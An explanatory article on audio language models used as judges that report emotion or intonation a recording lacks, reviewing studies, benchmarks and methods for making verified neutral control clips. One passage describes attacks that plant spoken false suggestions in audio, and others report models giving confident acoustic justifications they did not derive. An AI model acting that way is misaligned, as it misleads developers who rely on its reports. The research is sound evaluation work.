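# Hallucinated perception in audio judges: reports of emotion or intonation that a recording does not contain, and how to detect them

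## What an audio judge is and what it is asked to hear

An audio language model takes sound and text as input and answers in text. When asked about a recording, it can transcribe the words or describe the speaker's voice. An audio judge is an audio language model that developers use to score or compare recordings in place of human listeners. The recordings usually come from speech synthesizers and voice assistants, and developers ask the judge about qualities that a transcript leaves out, such as whether an assistant's apology sounded warm or a line of dialogue sounded angry.

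Cost is the main reason for using an audio judge, since human listeners have to start again each time a developer changes the system. Salesforce runs two audio judges on conversations with its voice agent, and *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) estimates that human rating there costs roughly a hundred times as much as the equivalent work by a model. Detecting emotion in speech is a routine part of the job. *Audio understanding*, Google's documentation page for Gemini developers, lists it among the standard uses. Some developers also use judges' scores as a reward signal when they train speech models.

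### From sound to text

A digital recording is a series of numbers, thousands for each second, that trace the air pressure at the microphone. A language model works on a much shorter sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), one for each word or piece of a word. *Towards General Auditory Intelligence* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes how models usually convert a recording into vectors and use them. An encoder, a neural network, takes in the sound, often as a spectrogram (a chart of the sound's energy at each frequency over time), and condenses it into vectors. An adapter, sometimes called a projector, converts those vectors into the form that the language model accepts for words. The language model then processes them together with the written prompt and produces its answer one piece of text at a time.

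Audio is heavily condensed before it reaches the language model. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) documents a model whose encoder represents sound as 25 frames a second. A further network merges every four frames into one vector, so the language model receives 6.25 vectors a second, or about nineteen for a three-second sentence. Each vector is long and can carry a good deal of detail, but all the information the language model gets about the recording's pitch, pace or breath must be in those nineteen.

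The information the vectors preserve depends partly on how the encoder was trained. *Where Does the Sound Go?* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that many audio language models use an encoder trained to transcribe speech, typically OpenAI's Whisper. A sentence's transcript should be the same whether the speaker is furious or half asleep, so this training may favor the words over how they are spoken.

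The language model therefore receives two kinds of evidence about a speaker's feelings in the same input: lexical cues in the words and acoustic cues in the sound of the voice. It has had extensive training on lexical cues, because developers usually start from a model already trained on text. That text includes many sentences in which people who win things are delighted. Nothing in the design forces the answer to depend on the acoustic cues, so the model can describe a voice fluently even when the sound had little influence on the description.

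### One clip or two

Judging takes two common forms. In pointwise judging the model receives one clip and gives it a score. A minimal prompt would be:

> Listen to the recording. How warm does the speaker's voice sound, from 1 (not at all warm) to 5 (very warm)? Answer with one number.

In pairwise judging it receives two clips and chooses between them:

> Here are two recordings of the same sentence. In which one does the speaker sound warmer? Answer "1", "2" or "tie".

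In the pointwise prompt from *Audio-Aware Large Language Models as Judges for Speaking Styles* (Chiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the model must list everything a style instruction demands, check the spoken words against the required text, assess each demand in turn, and then give a score. In the pairwise prompts from *AudioJudge* (Manakul, Gan and colleagues, 2025), it must give a written explanation with its verdict. In a third format, the model gives a label instead of a score. For example, a sample prompt in Google's German-language Gemini documentation (*Verständnis von Audioinhalten*) tells the model to identify the primary emotion of each segment of a recording as "Happy, Sad, Angry, or Neutral".

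Manakul and colleagues found pairwise judging consistently more reliable than pointwise judging, but pairwise results are harder to interpret when the error in question is hallucinated perception. A judge that prefers the second clip for warmth has not reported that the clip is warm, since both clips might be flat and the second slightly less so. A pointwise score of 4 for warmth does amount to such a report, which someone can check.

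### Emotion, tone and intonation

Speakers express themselves vocally through physical properties of sound. Pitch corresponds to how many times a second the vocal folds open and close, and software can trace it through a sentence as a curve in hertz. Loudness corresponds roughly to the energy of the sound, although the distance to the microphone also affects the recorded level. Duration covers the length of syllables and pauses, and therefore the pace of speech. Voice quality distinguishes a breathy, creaky or strained voice from an ordinary one at the same pitch and loudness, and it is reflected in how the energy spreads across frequencies. Prosody is the pitch, loudness, timing and rhythm of speech, as distinct from its words.

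Everyday language doesn't clearly separate intonation, tone and emotion. Intonation is the movement of pitch over a phrase, like the rise at the end of "You're leaving?" Tone is the attitude the voice conveys, such as warmth, sarcasm or boredom. (In the study of Mandarin and similar languages, "tone" means a pitch pattern that distinguishes one word from another.) Emotion is a state such as anger or joy, which listeners attribute to the speaker. An actor can sound furious without being angry, so a judge can properly report only what the voice expresses.

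The three call for different checks. A pitch curve can show whether a voice rose, but not whether it sounded happy, because a wide pitch range may go with joy, alarm or the ordinary manner of a children's presenter. The final authority on how a voice sounded is a group of listeners. Prompts often blur this distinction. The one that Manakul and colleagues wrote for judging vocal delivery defines tone as the expression of "emotion, mood, or attitude" and puts intonation under prosody, so a single verdict covers both measurable and unmeasurable claims.

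### Hallucinated perception

Hallucinated perception is a judge's report of an expressive feature that neither measurement nor a panel of listeners finds in the recording. Suppose someone reads "I can't believe we won" in a flat voice, with a narrow pitch range, level loudness and an even pace. When listeners are asked what the voice expresses, they choose "no particular emotion". An audio judge, given the same clip and question, answers that the speaker sounds thrilled. If the judge adds that the voice rises in pitch on "won", it has also reported an intonation, which the pitch curve alone is enough to refute.

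The error is attributing the thrill to the voice. If the question had been how the speaker probably feels about the result, "thrilled" would be a fair inference from the words. The term "perception" describes what the report is presented as, and implies nothing about whether the model has experiences.

Designers of audio judges have anticipated a similar mistake. In their prompt for comparing spoken replies, Manakul and colleagues warn the judge about a reply that contains the words "I am speaking excitedly" but sounds flat, and tell it to rank such a reply below one that sounds excited. The warning doesn't show how often the judge makes this mistake, either with the warning or without it.

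### The case for audio judges

The most direct evidence that audio judges can assess speaking style comes from Chiang and colleagues. They wrote 20 short texts, each with a style instruction, such as to speak in a trembling, frightened voice or to sound sarcastic and pause before the last two words. Four speech models (GPT-4o audio, GPT-4o mini audio, Step-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni) performed all 20, producing 80 recordings. Human evaluators and two audio judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the December 2024 version of GPT-4o audio, scored the recordings on the same five-point scale. A score of 1 meant that the recording departed from the required text. Scores of 2 to 5 meant that it kept to the text and followed none, less than half, more than half or all of the style instruction, respectively.

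The researchers then calculated Pearson's correlation coefficient, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they have no linear relation. Pairs of human evaluators averaged 0.596. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.640 with the humans, and GPT-4o audio averaged 0.355. Gemini therefore agreed with a typical human slightly better than another human did. Part of that lead may come from the researchers combining five answers from the judge for every clip, which reduces chance variation. Gemini's correlation stayed between 0.640 and 0.649 when they varied the randomness of its output, and both judges picked the same best speech model as the humans.

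The results of a second task were less reassuring. Each speech model played both parts in a dialogue, such as a couple saying goodbye before one of them leaves for the army, and the evaluators scored a one-minute excerpt for style. They also scored human actors in recorded dialogues.

| Who spoke | GPT-4o audio's score | Gemini 2.5 Pro's score | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human actors | 4.32 | 4.65 | 4.03 |
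| GPT-4o audio | 4.04 | 4.34 | 3.39 |
| GPT-4o mini audio | 4.18 | 4.13 | 3.29 |
| Step-Audio | 3.87 | 3.26 | 2.28 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 3.62 | 3.09 | 2.40 |

Both judges consistently gave higher scores than people did. The gap for GPT-4o audio was largest where the human scores were lowest. It gave Step-Audio 3.87, compared with 2.28 from people, but scored the human actors only 0.29 higher than people did.

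GPT-4o audio's over-scoring of Step-Audio's voice does not show that it heard expression that was not there, because the scoring prompt also grades content. The prompt reserves 2 for dialogue with poor content, whatever the style, and gives 3 to dialogue with good content and flat delivery. (The main text of the paper instead describes 2 to 5 as grades of style alone.) A human who found the script clumsy and a judge that rated it acceptable could therefore differ by a point or more while agreeing about the voice. A lenient judge could also detect the same modest liveliness that people hear and give it a higher score. Over-scoring is a reason to suspect hallucinated perception, but confirming it requires a clip known to be flat and a report that names something expressive in it.

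### Why agreement is not enough

In that same role-playing task, GPT-4o audio's scores correlated with human scores at 0.305, which is higher than the 0.253 between one human and another. A judge can thus over-score badly and still pass the usual test. The reason is in the formula. For human scores *x* and judge's scores *y*,

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

where x̄ and ȳ are the two averages. Because the formula subtracts each rater's own average first, any constant excess disappears. If people give three flat clips 1, 2 and 3 for warmth and the judge gives them 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is a perfect 1. Sayyad and colleagues met the problem from the other side when they swapped one Gemini model for another in 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked conversations about as well as its predecessor had, yet scored several qualities markedly lower than the human raters did.

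A second difficulty is that words usually match the voice in ordinary speech, so a judge that worked only from the transcript would often be right. If words and voice agree in 90 of 100 clips, such a judge gets those 90 right and, in the other ten, reports an emotion that the voice does not carry. Even the correlation of 0.640 may partly reflect the words, because the lowest score on that scale depends only on whether the speaker kept to the text. Chiang and colleagues also noticed that two of the speech models sometimes read the word "sigh" aloud instead of sighing, which a transcript alone would show.

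Averaging also hides errors. AudioJudge, the other early systematic study, by Manakul and colleagues, used audio judges to rank 13 speech systems by their spoken replies. A panel of three differently prompted judges, all running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached a rank correlation of 0.91 with human preferences. On single pairs of clips, GPT-4o audio with a basic prompt picked the faster speaker 46.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and 77.8 percent for people. The two results come from different models and tasks, but they are compatible in principle, because over many clips random mistakes cancel out and mistakes that favor no particular system leave the ranking intact. That may be enough for a developer choosing between two speech systems, but someone who wants to know whether a particular caller sounded angry has to rely on the judgment of a single clip.

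Researchers can keep a judge from relying on the words by holding them fixed. In *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026) had a speech synthesizer speak each of 189 sentences in two contrasting emotions and wrote a suitable reply to each version. The judge received one version and chose between the two replies, so a judge without access to the voice would be right half the time. Gemini 3 Pro did best, scoring 65.3 percent when explicitly instructed to attend to emotion and prosody. People also found the task hard, with a median of 63 percent, so the model's low score is weak evidence on its own that it cannot hear the emotion. The same model scored 91 percent when it received both versions and both replies and had to match them, which shows that it could tell the voices apart but often failed to use the difference when judging a single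 clip.

*Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation* (Park, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges on recordings in which actors speak two emotionally neutral sentences in eight ways, one of them neutral. The judges had to name the emotion from the sound alone. Their accuracy ranged from 0.13, which is chance level, to 0.68 for the open model Audio Flamingo 3; Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.47 and GPT-Audio 1.5 scored 0.29. A smaller model trained only to name emotions in voices scored 0.80 on the same clips. These accuracy scores don't distinguish between misnaming an emotion that is in the voice, such as calling an angry clip fearful, and reporting one that isn't there, such as calling a neutral clip fearful.

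## How hallucinated perception differs from other model errors

Audio language models misname emotions and report ones that are absent, but they also make errors unrelated to the voice, and researchers call many of these errors hallucinations as well. The different kinds of error need to be distinguished because evidence that refutes one kind often does not refute another.

### Five errors

An invented fact concerns the world outside the recording. *MISHAP-Bench* (Soi, Segalini and colleagues, 2026), a test of ten audio language models, gives the example of a model claiming that the song in a clip won an award it never received. Someone can refute that claim by checking a list of prizewinners, without playing the clip.

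When a model invents a sound event, it makes a false claim about the recording itself. In *From Attention to Semantics* (Sun, Lv and colleagues, 2026), the open model Audio Flamingo 3 describes a clip of people talking and water flowing, and adds a bleating goat that is not in the recording. Of the sound events that three open models named in clips from one collection, 24 to 39 percent were absent, compared with 3 to 13 percent in a second collection.

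The other three errors concern the voice. Zeng, Song and colleagues (2026) show an example of each in *Multi-Faceted Evaluation and Mitigation of Emotion Hallucinations in MLLMs*. They tested 19 models that describe people's emotions from video, sound or both.

- Wrong choice between emotions: R1-Omni described a woman saying "I'm sorry, I'm wrong" as aggressive and angry, when she was sad.
- Missed emotion: Qwen2.5-Omni described a man talking fondly about cats as neutral and calm.
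- Hallucinated perception: AffectGPT reported a "trembling voice" in a speaker who was calm and composed.

A two-by-two table shows how these three errors relate.

| | Judge reports a feature | Judge reports none |
|---|---|---|
| Expressive voice | Correct report, or wrong choice of emotion | Missed emotion |
| Neutral voice | Hallucinated perception | Correct report of neutrality |

The table covers only claims about a voice, so it excludes invented facts and invented sound events. The hit rate comes from the top row and the false-alarm rate from the bottom row.

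The boundary between a wrong choice and hallucinated perception is partly a convention. Strictly speaking, R1-Omni also hallucinated, because it reported anger that the woman's voice did not contain. But her voice did carry emotion, and the model may have detected it and mislabeled it. Neutral clips are a cleaner test because they contain no emotion to mislabel.

Claims about pitch and loudness need a separate table. R1-Omni also reported a "noticeable increase in volume" during the apology, and Zeng and colleagues mark this claim as false. A voice can be very emotional without getting louder, so the rows for this claim would be "volume rises" and "volume does not rise".

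Published figures often count different kinds of error together. In *EmotionHallucer*, the first benchmark for hallucinations about emotion, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2025) define a category error as naming a "nonexistent or inappropriate" emotion, which covers both calling a neutral clip angry and calling a sad clip angry. A small experiment in *Benchmarking Contextual and Paralinguistic Reasoning in Speech-LLMs* (2025) also doesn't separate these errors. The researchers rewrote 27 questions so that each named an emotion opposed to the one in the recording. The model gave answers consistent with the recording in 17 cases, and the researchers describe the other ten answers only as "inconsistent or hallucinated".

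Zeng and colleagues report a larger figure. They split each model's answer into single claims and had other models check each claim against the evidence. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, 27.6 percent of claims about the voice lacked support, compared with 7.0 percent of claims about facial expressions. Voices thus seem to be a particular weakness, but the 27.6 percent is not a false-alarm rate, because it is a share of claims rather than of neutral clips and includes claims that name the wrong emotion. One of the checking models, Qwen2.5-Omni, failed the same test on 24.8 percent of its own claims about voices. Still, on a sample of 100 answers, the automatic scores correlated at 0.84 with those of three human experts.

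### Asking about a sound that is not there

Researchers began testing for invented sound events before invented emotion or intonation, and the problem is better defined. Kuan, Huang and Lee (2024), in *Understanding Sounds, Missing the Questions*, describe their study as the first of this problem in audio language models. They asked questions such as "Is there a sound of a dog in the audio?", half about sounds in the clip and half about absent ones. They chose the absent sounds at random, from the most common sounds in the dataset, or from the sounds that most often accompany those in the clip. Qwen-Audio-Chat correctly denied 33, 21 and 17 percent of the sounds in these three groups, respectively. Absent sounds that suit the scene are harder to deny, and a cheerful sentence may likewise make it harder to deny a cheerful voice that the recording does not contain.

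In *HalluAudio*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) widened the range to 5,720 questions about speech, music and everyday sounds. For 257 of them, they randomly chose a sound that was not in the recording and asked whether the recording contained it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models they tested, all from 2025 or earlier.

| Model | Sound present | Sound absent |
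|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 88.0 | 98.2 |
| MiMo-Audio | 71.5 | 95.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.1 | 78.2 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 95.4 | 39.8 |
| Kimi-Audio | 93.6 | 6.4 |

Kimi-Audio's two scores suggest that it answers yes to nearly everything. A test that asked only about sounds present in the recordings would have ranked it above Qwen2.5-Omni. Gemini 2.5 Flash has the opposite problem, partly because it often refused to answer and refusals counted as errors.

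Yes-or-no questions can miss hallucinations because, as Soi and colleagues point out, a correct answer may come with unsupported details. For example, a judge may correctly call a speaker sad but also report a sob that isn't in the recording. They therefore wrote 12,000 open questions about 3,000 clips, many with a false premise, such as how many times a cat meows in a recording of a doorbell. A model could pass by correcting the premise or by saying that it could not tell. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the newest model in these comparisons, made at least one unsupported claim in 36.5 percent of its answers. The rate in ordinary use could be much lower, because half the questions concern facts outside the recording and all of them were designed to provoke errors.

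In *Audio Hallucination Attacks*, Seth, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested how a false premise in a question affects the answer. Gemini 3 Pro wrongly accepted a random absent sound in 10.9 percent of cases when they asked whether it was present, and in 59.7 percent when the question assumed it was. They also put the suggestion into the recording itself, using a synthetic voice at the start of a clip that said, for instance, "Wait, I definitely heard a dog barking in the distance." When they asked for a description of everything audible, Gemini 3 Pro included the absent sound in 39 percent of the clips where that sound suited the scene. Of all these tests, this one most resembles an emotional sentence spoken in a neutral voice, because the misleading words are part of the audio.

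### Why a bark is easier to label than irritation

All these tests depend on knowing that a sound is absent, which is easy to establish for everyday sounds. *SpotSound* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) takes a description of a sound from elsewhere in its data and labels that sound absent from a clip if the description does not appear in the clip's annotations and shares no words with the description of the sound that is there. On one set of clips, Audio Flamingo 3 recognized 89.1 percent of present sounds and rejected 76.0 percent of absent ones.

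Some sounds are ambiguous, but there are few enough that researchers can discard them. Seth and colleagues kept a clip only if several people's written descriptions of it agreed on the main sounds. Zhao and colleagues revised or dropped 4 to 5 percent of their questions because the annotators disagreed. Agreement on the rest was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.91 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement at chance level).

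The same shortcut fails for irritation. If annotators label a voice "sad" but not "irritated", it may still sound irritated, because people can hear both at once. The main dataset that Zeng and colleagues used allows for this by letting each clip have several emotions.

Expression is also a matter of degree, unlike the presence of a sound such as a bark. A voice can be so slightly irritated that listeners disagree about whether it is irritated at all. Xing and colleagues count exaggerating or understating an emotion's strength as a separate error. Suppose that four in ten listeners hear slight irritation in a clip. A judge that reports fury is plainly wrong, but one that reports slight irritation matches a large minority of listeners. Whether the report of slight irritation counts as hallucinated depends on how many listeners the tester requires to have heard it, a number best set before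 running the judge.

A claim about an award can be checked against a list of prizewinners, but no outside record can settle whether a recording contains the emotion or intonation a judge reports. The speaker's own account cannot settle it either, since an irritated person can sound calm. Where measurement cannot decide, only listeners can, and they also understand the words, so the meaning of the sentence may influence them as well as the judge.

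The speaker's words also make the error hard to notice for anyone who reads the judge's report without playing the clip. "The speaker sounds thrilled" seems plausible beside the line "I can't believe we won", whereas a report of a goat in an office recording would look suspicious.

Benchmarks that test for invented sounds do little to fill this gap. For the speech clips in *MISHAP-Bench*, a text model checks answers against a transcript, which could neither confirm nor refute a claim that the speaker sounded weary. The topics of *HalluAudio*'s speech questions include word order and overlapping voices, but not emotion or intonation. The closest are questions about which of two utterances of a word was faster or louder. None of the eleven models tested on speech got more than 51.5 percent right on either the speed or the loudness questions, about what guessing would achieve.

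### Right by accident

Words and voice usually convey the same emotion, so a judge can correctly report the emotion in a voice by relying only on the words. If someone shouts "I can't believe we won" with obvious joy and the judge infers the joy from the words, the report is true and belongs in the top left cell of the table.

In *Audio Understanding Experiment* (2026), Rosehill gave a model 49 prompts about a single 21-minute recording. The model correctly placed the speaker in Jerusalem, but the speaker had said that he lived there. It also estimated his height at 178 cm, citing "formant spacing" (formants are resonances of the vocal tract) without giving a measurement. Rosehill notes that the figure matches the average for men. One recording is little evidence of how often this happens, but it shows that a model's use of technical terms does not prove that it analyzed the acoustics.

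Even a corrected answer can be right for the wrong reason. After Zeng and colleagues applied their method for reducing errors, Qwen2.5-Omni described the man who loves cats as affectionate, which they count as correct. Its explanation first cites the subtitle, in which he says that he loves cats, and then adds that his tone, face and gestures together "likely" convey warmth. If the model had detected warmth in his voice, it would not have needed to infer it from the subtitle.

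Xing and colleagues classify such cases as "reasoning cue" errors, in which a model overlooks, misreads or invents a piece of evidence, even if it names the right emotion. This category helps only when the model states its evidence, and the stated reason may itself be invented. A more reliable check is to change the voice while keeping the words the same, as Miller and colleagues did with sentences whose wording favors no emotion.

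A judge can also be right by accident on neutral clips. If the speaker reads a train timetable in a neutral voice, a judge that uses only the transcript will probably report, correctly, that there is no emotion. A judge that ignores the voice could therefore have a very low false-alarm rate on a test built entirely from such clips.

### Is "hallucination" the right word?

One objection to the term "hallucination" is that it suggests the judge made something up, when inferring feelings from words is reasonable. A friend who heard someone say "My dog died this morning" in a flat voice would infer that the speaker was probably sad, and a judge that answers "sad" has drawn the same inference.

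As with the flatly spoken "I can't believe we won", the answer is an error only if the question was how the voice sounds, not what the speaker probably feels. *MISHAP-Bench* defines a hallucination as something presented as fact without support from the relevant evidence. This definition leads to the same result, because the relevant evidence for a question about the voice is the sound.

In their scoring, Zeng and colleagues check claims about the voice against the audio, and conclusions about the speaker's emotional state against all the evidence, including the words. An answer can pass one check and fail the other. For example, "She is probably grieving" may be well supported by what the speaker says, even if the next sentence, "her voice breaks", is false.

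The term "hallucinated perception" describes the false report and leaves its cause to be established by testing. "Misattribution" would assume that the judge got the emotion or intonation from the words and attributed it to the voice. That often happens, but in AffectGPT's "trembling voice" example, the subtitle was about years without setbacks, which hardly suggests trembling.

Researchers use "hallucination" too broadly for the word to be clear on its own. In their 2025 survey, *Towards Holistic Evaluation of Large Audio-Language Models*, Yang, Ho and Lee define it as "non-factual or unsupported outputs", and the studies they discuss under that heading all concern absent objects and events. Zhao and colleagues extend the term to needless refusals, although a model that refuses to answer has reported nothing. A low hallucination rate on a general audio benchmark is therefore weak evidence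 that a model will describe voices accurately.

A tester can count an emotion label as hallucinated perception only if the question was limited to the sound of the voice or the answer makes an explicit claim about that sound, such as "she sounds happy". Many prompts are unclear about what to judge. Google's sample prompt for labeling emotions, for instance, does not specify whether the words count as evidence. If a speaker says "I can't believe we won" in a flat voice and a model labels it happy, the model has followed one reasonable reading of that prompt.

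## Making control recordings that are known to be neutral

A judge that reports joy in a flat voice is wrong only if the voice was flat, and a clip labeled "neutral" in a dataset may not be. The tester has to establish neutrality independently by choosing a source of recordings, measuring them, playing them to listeners, and keeping only the clips that pass. Measurement comes before listening because it costs little and removes the worst candidates before the tester pays listeners.

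### Choosing a source

The usual starting point is an acted corpus, in which speakers perform set sentences in several emotions, normally including neutral. Livingstone and Russo (2018) recorded 24 professional actors in Toronto for *The Ryerson Audio-Visual Database of Emotional Speech and Song (RAVDESS)*. The *Crowd Sourced Emotional Multimodal Actors Dataset (CREMA-D)* (Cao, Cooper and colleagues, 2017) is larger, with 91 actors. The Emotional Speech Database (ESD), introduced in *Emotional Voice Conversion* (2021), has fewer speakers but far more sentences.

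| Corpus | English speakers | Different sentences | Neutral spoken clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVDESS | 24 | 2 | 96 |
| CREMA-D | 91 | 12 | about 1,090 |
| ESD | 10 | up to 350 | 3,500 |

The main reason to use RAVDESS and CREMA-D is that people have already rated their clips. Ten people rated each RAVDESS recording, and Livingstone and Russo published the results clip by clip, so a tester can choose the clips that listeners found most neutral. For CREMA-D, 2,443 people rated clips, some of them from the sound alone. Cao and colleagues report that raters using only sound named the intended emotion just 40.9 percent of the time, but did best on neutral.

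Livingstone and Russo cite earlier studies in which neutral performances came across as slightly negative, possibly because the performers were unsure how to convey neutrality. They added a "calm" category to RAVDESS as a second baseline. RAVDESS also has only a few sentences, and a judge that behaves well on "Kids are talking by the door" may behave differently on other material.

The judge may have trained on the clips in any public corpus. Such clips are standard training material for emotion recognition. *FedEmoNet*, for example, trains on RAVDESS and reserves CREMA-D for testing. A judge that had memorized the RAVDESS clips could label the neutral ones correctly, which would make its false-alarm rate lower than on unfamiliar speech. Testers usually cannot check what a closed model trained on, but they can compare its false-alarm rates on public clips and on new recordings of a similar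 kind. A much lower rate on the public clips would suggest that the judge had trained on them.

New recordings avoid this risk if the tester keeps them private, and they let the tester choose the speakers, accents and sentences. They take more work, though, and people not used to a microphone may sound tense. Listeners in *How Psychological Stress Affects Emotional Prosody* could tell whether speakers were under stress. A practice session and several takes of each sentence should help.

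Synthetic speech is inexpensive and lets one voice say any number of sentences, but people do not always hear the emotion that was requested. *Evaluating Emotion Recognition in Spoken Language Models on Emotionally Incongruent Speech* (Corrêa, Lima and colleagues, 2025) used three synthesizers to speak 104 sentences in angry, happy, neutral and sad voices, each modeled on about 30 seconds of speech from ESD. Forty people then named the emotion in a sample of the clips. They chose the intended emotion for 39.4 percent of clips from StyleTTS2, 58.1 percent from CosyVoice2 and 62.0 percent from F5-TTS, compared with 70.8 percent for real recordings and 25 percent expected from guessing. These figures combine all four emotions, and many of the sentences had emotional words that conflicted with the voice, so listeners may recognize plain neutral clips more often. In *The Emotional Voices Database*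 (2018), listeners who compared two neutral synthetic clips classified them correctly 90 to 98 percent of the time.

Prompting a synthesizer for a flat voice doesn't guarantee one either. Li, Nayak and Coler (2026), in *What Makes Synthetic Speech Sound Sarcastic?*, prompted Qwen3-TTS for either a lively pitch or "a completely flat, monotone pitch". The standard deviation of pitch averaged 39.7 Hz in the lively clips and 35.0 Hz in the clips meant to be flat. To get a clear contrast, they generated 100 candidates for every combination of sentence and style and selected clips by measurement.

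### Measuring a voice against itself

Pitch in hertz is hard to compare between speakers. A movement from 100 to 120 Hz is 3.2 semitones (a semitone is the step between neighboring piano keys), but one from 200 to 220 Hz is only 1.7. The conversion is

s = 12 · log₂(f / f₀)

where f is the measured pitch and f₀ is a reference, such as the speaker's median pitch. The standard deviation of *s* over the clip gives its pitch variation. For loudness range, the tester can take the difference in decibels between the 95th and 5th percentiles of the sound level, leaving out pauses. Speaking rate is the number of syllables per second.

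Each value is hard to interpret without the same speaker's usual value for comparison. Major and Chatterjee (2026), in *Acoustic analyses of the RAVDESS corpus of emotional stimuli*, measured all 1,440 spoken clips in RAVDESS and compared each emotional clip with the same actor's neutral speech. They kept pitch variation in hertz and divided it by the speaker's mean neutral pitch, because they argued that variation in semitones has no clear perceptual counterpart. Dividing by mean pitch and using semitones both correct for a naturally high or low voice.

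Their results also show why a limit on pitch variation is not enough. At normal intensity, the actors varied their pitch more when angry, disgusted or happy than when calm, sad or fearful. Such a limit would remove many lively clips and let sad and fearful ones through. The averages for one Australian speaker in *Cortical haemodynamic responses predict individual ability to recognise vocal emotions* (Moffat, Başkent and colleagues, 2023) show similar gaps in the other measures.

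| Delivery | Mean pitch (Hz) | Level (dB below the loudest recording) | Syllables per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 241 | 1.0 | 4.5 |
| Happy | 243 | 11.0 | 5.6 |
| Sad | 216 | 17.8 | 4.7 |
| Unemotional | 167 | 15.0 | 4.7 |

Speaking rate doesn't distinguish this speaker's sad voice from her unemotional one, and the two differ in level by less than 3 decibels, which a small movement toward the microphone could produce. Her unemotional voice also varied widely in pitch, from 78 to 237 Hz (about 19 semitones), although pitch-tracking errors may account for the extremes. A tester should therefore set a lower limit on pitch variation as well as an upper one, because a clip with much less variation than is usual for the speaker may sound bored.

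A specialist classifier, a smaller model trained to label the emotion in a voice, is useful as a second check only if the tester knows how often it is wrong on similar recordings. Corrêa and colleagues trained one on part of ESD and ran it on their synthetic clips. Its label matched the intended emotion 46 to 53 percent of the time, depending on the synthesizer and the type of sentence. The synthesizers probably caused some of the mismatches, since people often missed the intended emotion too.

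The tester can find the classifier's error rate by running it on clips that listeners have already accepted as neutral and counting how many it labels emotional. If it flags 20 out of 100, a flag on a new clip is weak evidence of emotion and justifies only closer listening. Automatically discarding flagged clips would also bias the test, because the remaining clips would be easy for a machine to classify as neutral and the judge's false-alarm rate might come out too low.

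### What people hear in a neutral voice

Listeners' judgments decide whether a clip counts as neutral, but listeners sometimes hear emotion in neutral speech. When Livingstone and Russo played only the audio of the neutral spoken clips from RAVDESS, 91 percent of answers were "neutral" or "calm", both of which counted as correct. The other 9 percent named another emotion or chose "None of these are correct".

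Listeners disagree more about everyday speech. In *Analysis of emotional prosody as a tool for differential diagnosis*, listeners judged how healthy speakers sounded when describing a picture. They called the voice neutral in 65 percent of their answers, happy in 9 percent, angry in 8 percent, and fearful in 8 percent. Some speakers may really have been amused or nervous, so the 35 percent of answers that weren't neutral may not all have been false alarms. We can't tell how many were without another source of evidence.

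*ERP evidence for the recognition of emotional prosody* offers one possible explanation. People took longer to identify neutral voices than happy or angry ones, and the researchers suggest that a neutral voice may call up positive or negative associations that the listener then has to set aside. The mistakes may also lean toward one emotion. In the study by Moffat and colleagues, listeners who misjudged unemotional speech most often called it sad, even though the sentences were built around invented words, such as "the ziffox is dorval".

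Individual listeners differ too. The seven raters of the Mandarin recordings in *MES-P* (2018) recognized 86.5 percent of the intended emotions on average, with a standard deviation of 6 points between raters, and often confused moderate anger with neutral. When Li and colleagues asked 66 people to rate sarcasm, the agreement between single listeners was 0.15 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but the reliability of the averaged ratings was 0.92. One colleague's opinion that a clip sounds neutral is therefore poor evidence, though a panel's average can be stable.

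Who is speaking and who is listening also affect what counts as neutral:

- **Habitual pitch.** Someone whose ordinary voice is low and even may sound bored to strangers. Comparison with the speaker's other recordings corrects the measurements, but a listener who hears a single clip cannot make the same correction.
- **Age and health.** The RAVDESS actors were 21 to 33 years old, so their ratings are little guide to how listeners hear older voices. In the picture-description study, listeners called speakers with vascular dementia neutral in only 41 percent of answers and sad in 22 percent, although this group accounted for just 37 answers.
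- **Accent and culture.** People recognize emotion better in speakers from their own cultural group. Livingstone and Russo recruited their actors and raters from the same region partly for this reason.
- **Language.** Listeners in five countries heard Finnish speakers read nonsense text for *Perception of emotionally loaded vocal expressions*. The Finns were the least likely to hear neutrality and the most likely to hear joy and interest. In Mandarin, emotion also alters the tones that distinguish words, according to *Emotional tones of voice affect the acoustics and perception of Mandarin tones*. Pitch limits derived from English would not carry over.

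The answer options matter as much as the choice of listeners. In *Unfolding and dynamics of affect bursts decoding in humans*, participants had to choose from a fixed list and tended to pick "neutral" when a sound was too short to judge. The researchers recommend giving unsure listeners another option. For control clips, the list should include both "no particular emotion" and "cannot tell", so that clips listeners can't judge aren't counted as neutral. The researchers also suspect that participants tried to spread their answers evenly over the categories, so it may help to tell the panel that some answers could be much more common than others.

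Because people report emotion in neutral clips, zero is the wrong standard for a judge. The right comparison is the panel's own false-alarm rate:

panel's false-alarm rate = answers that name an expressive feature / all answers about neutral clips

If individual listeners name an emotion in 9 percent of their answers and a judge does so in 12 percent, the judge is only slightly worse than a typical person. The comparison requires the same clips, question and answer options for both, and listeners who did not help select the clips. If a tester keeps only the clips in which a panel heard no emotion, that panel's false-alarm rate on those clips is zero by construction, even though some will have passed by luck. The tester therefore needs a second panel to measure the human rate fairly.

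### Flattened speech is a different control

Some testers may prefer to remove the expression with software instead of searching for speech that has none. The result is flattened speech, which is useful but does not replace natural neutral speech. To make it:

1. Extract the pitch track. Praat, a free program for analyzing speech, can estimate pitch every hundredth of a second. The search range has to fit the speaker. *Gibbs Sampling with People* (2020) used 100 to 500 Hz, which would miss parts of many low male voices. Major and Chatterjee used a script that estimates the range separately for each recording.
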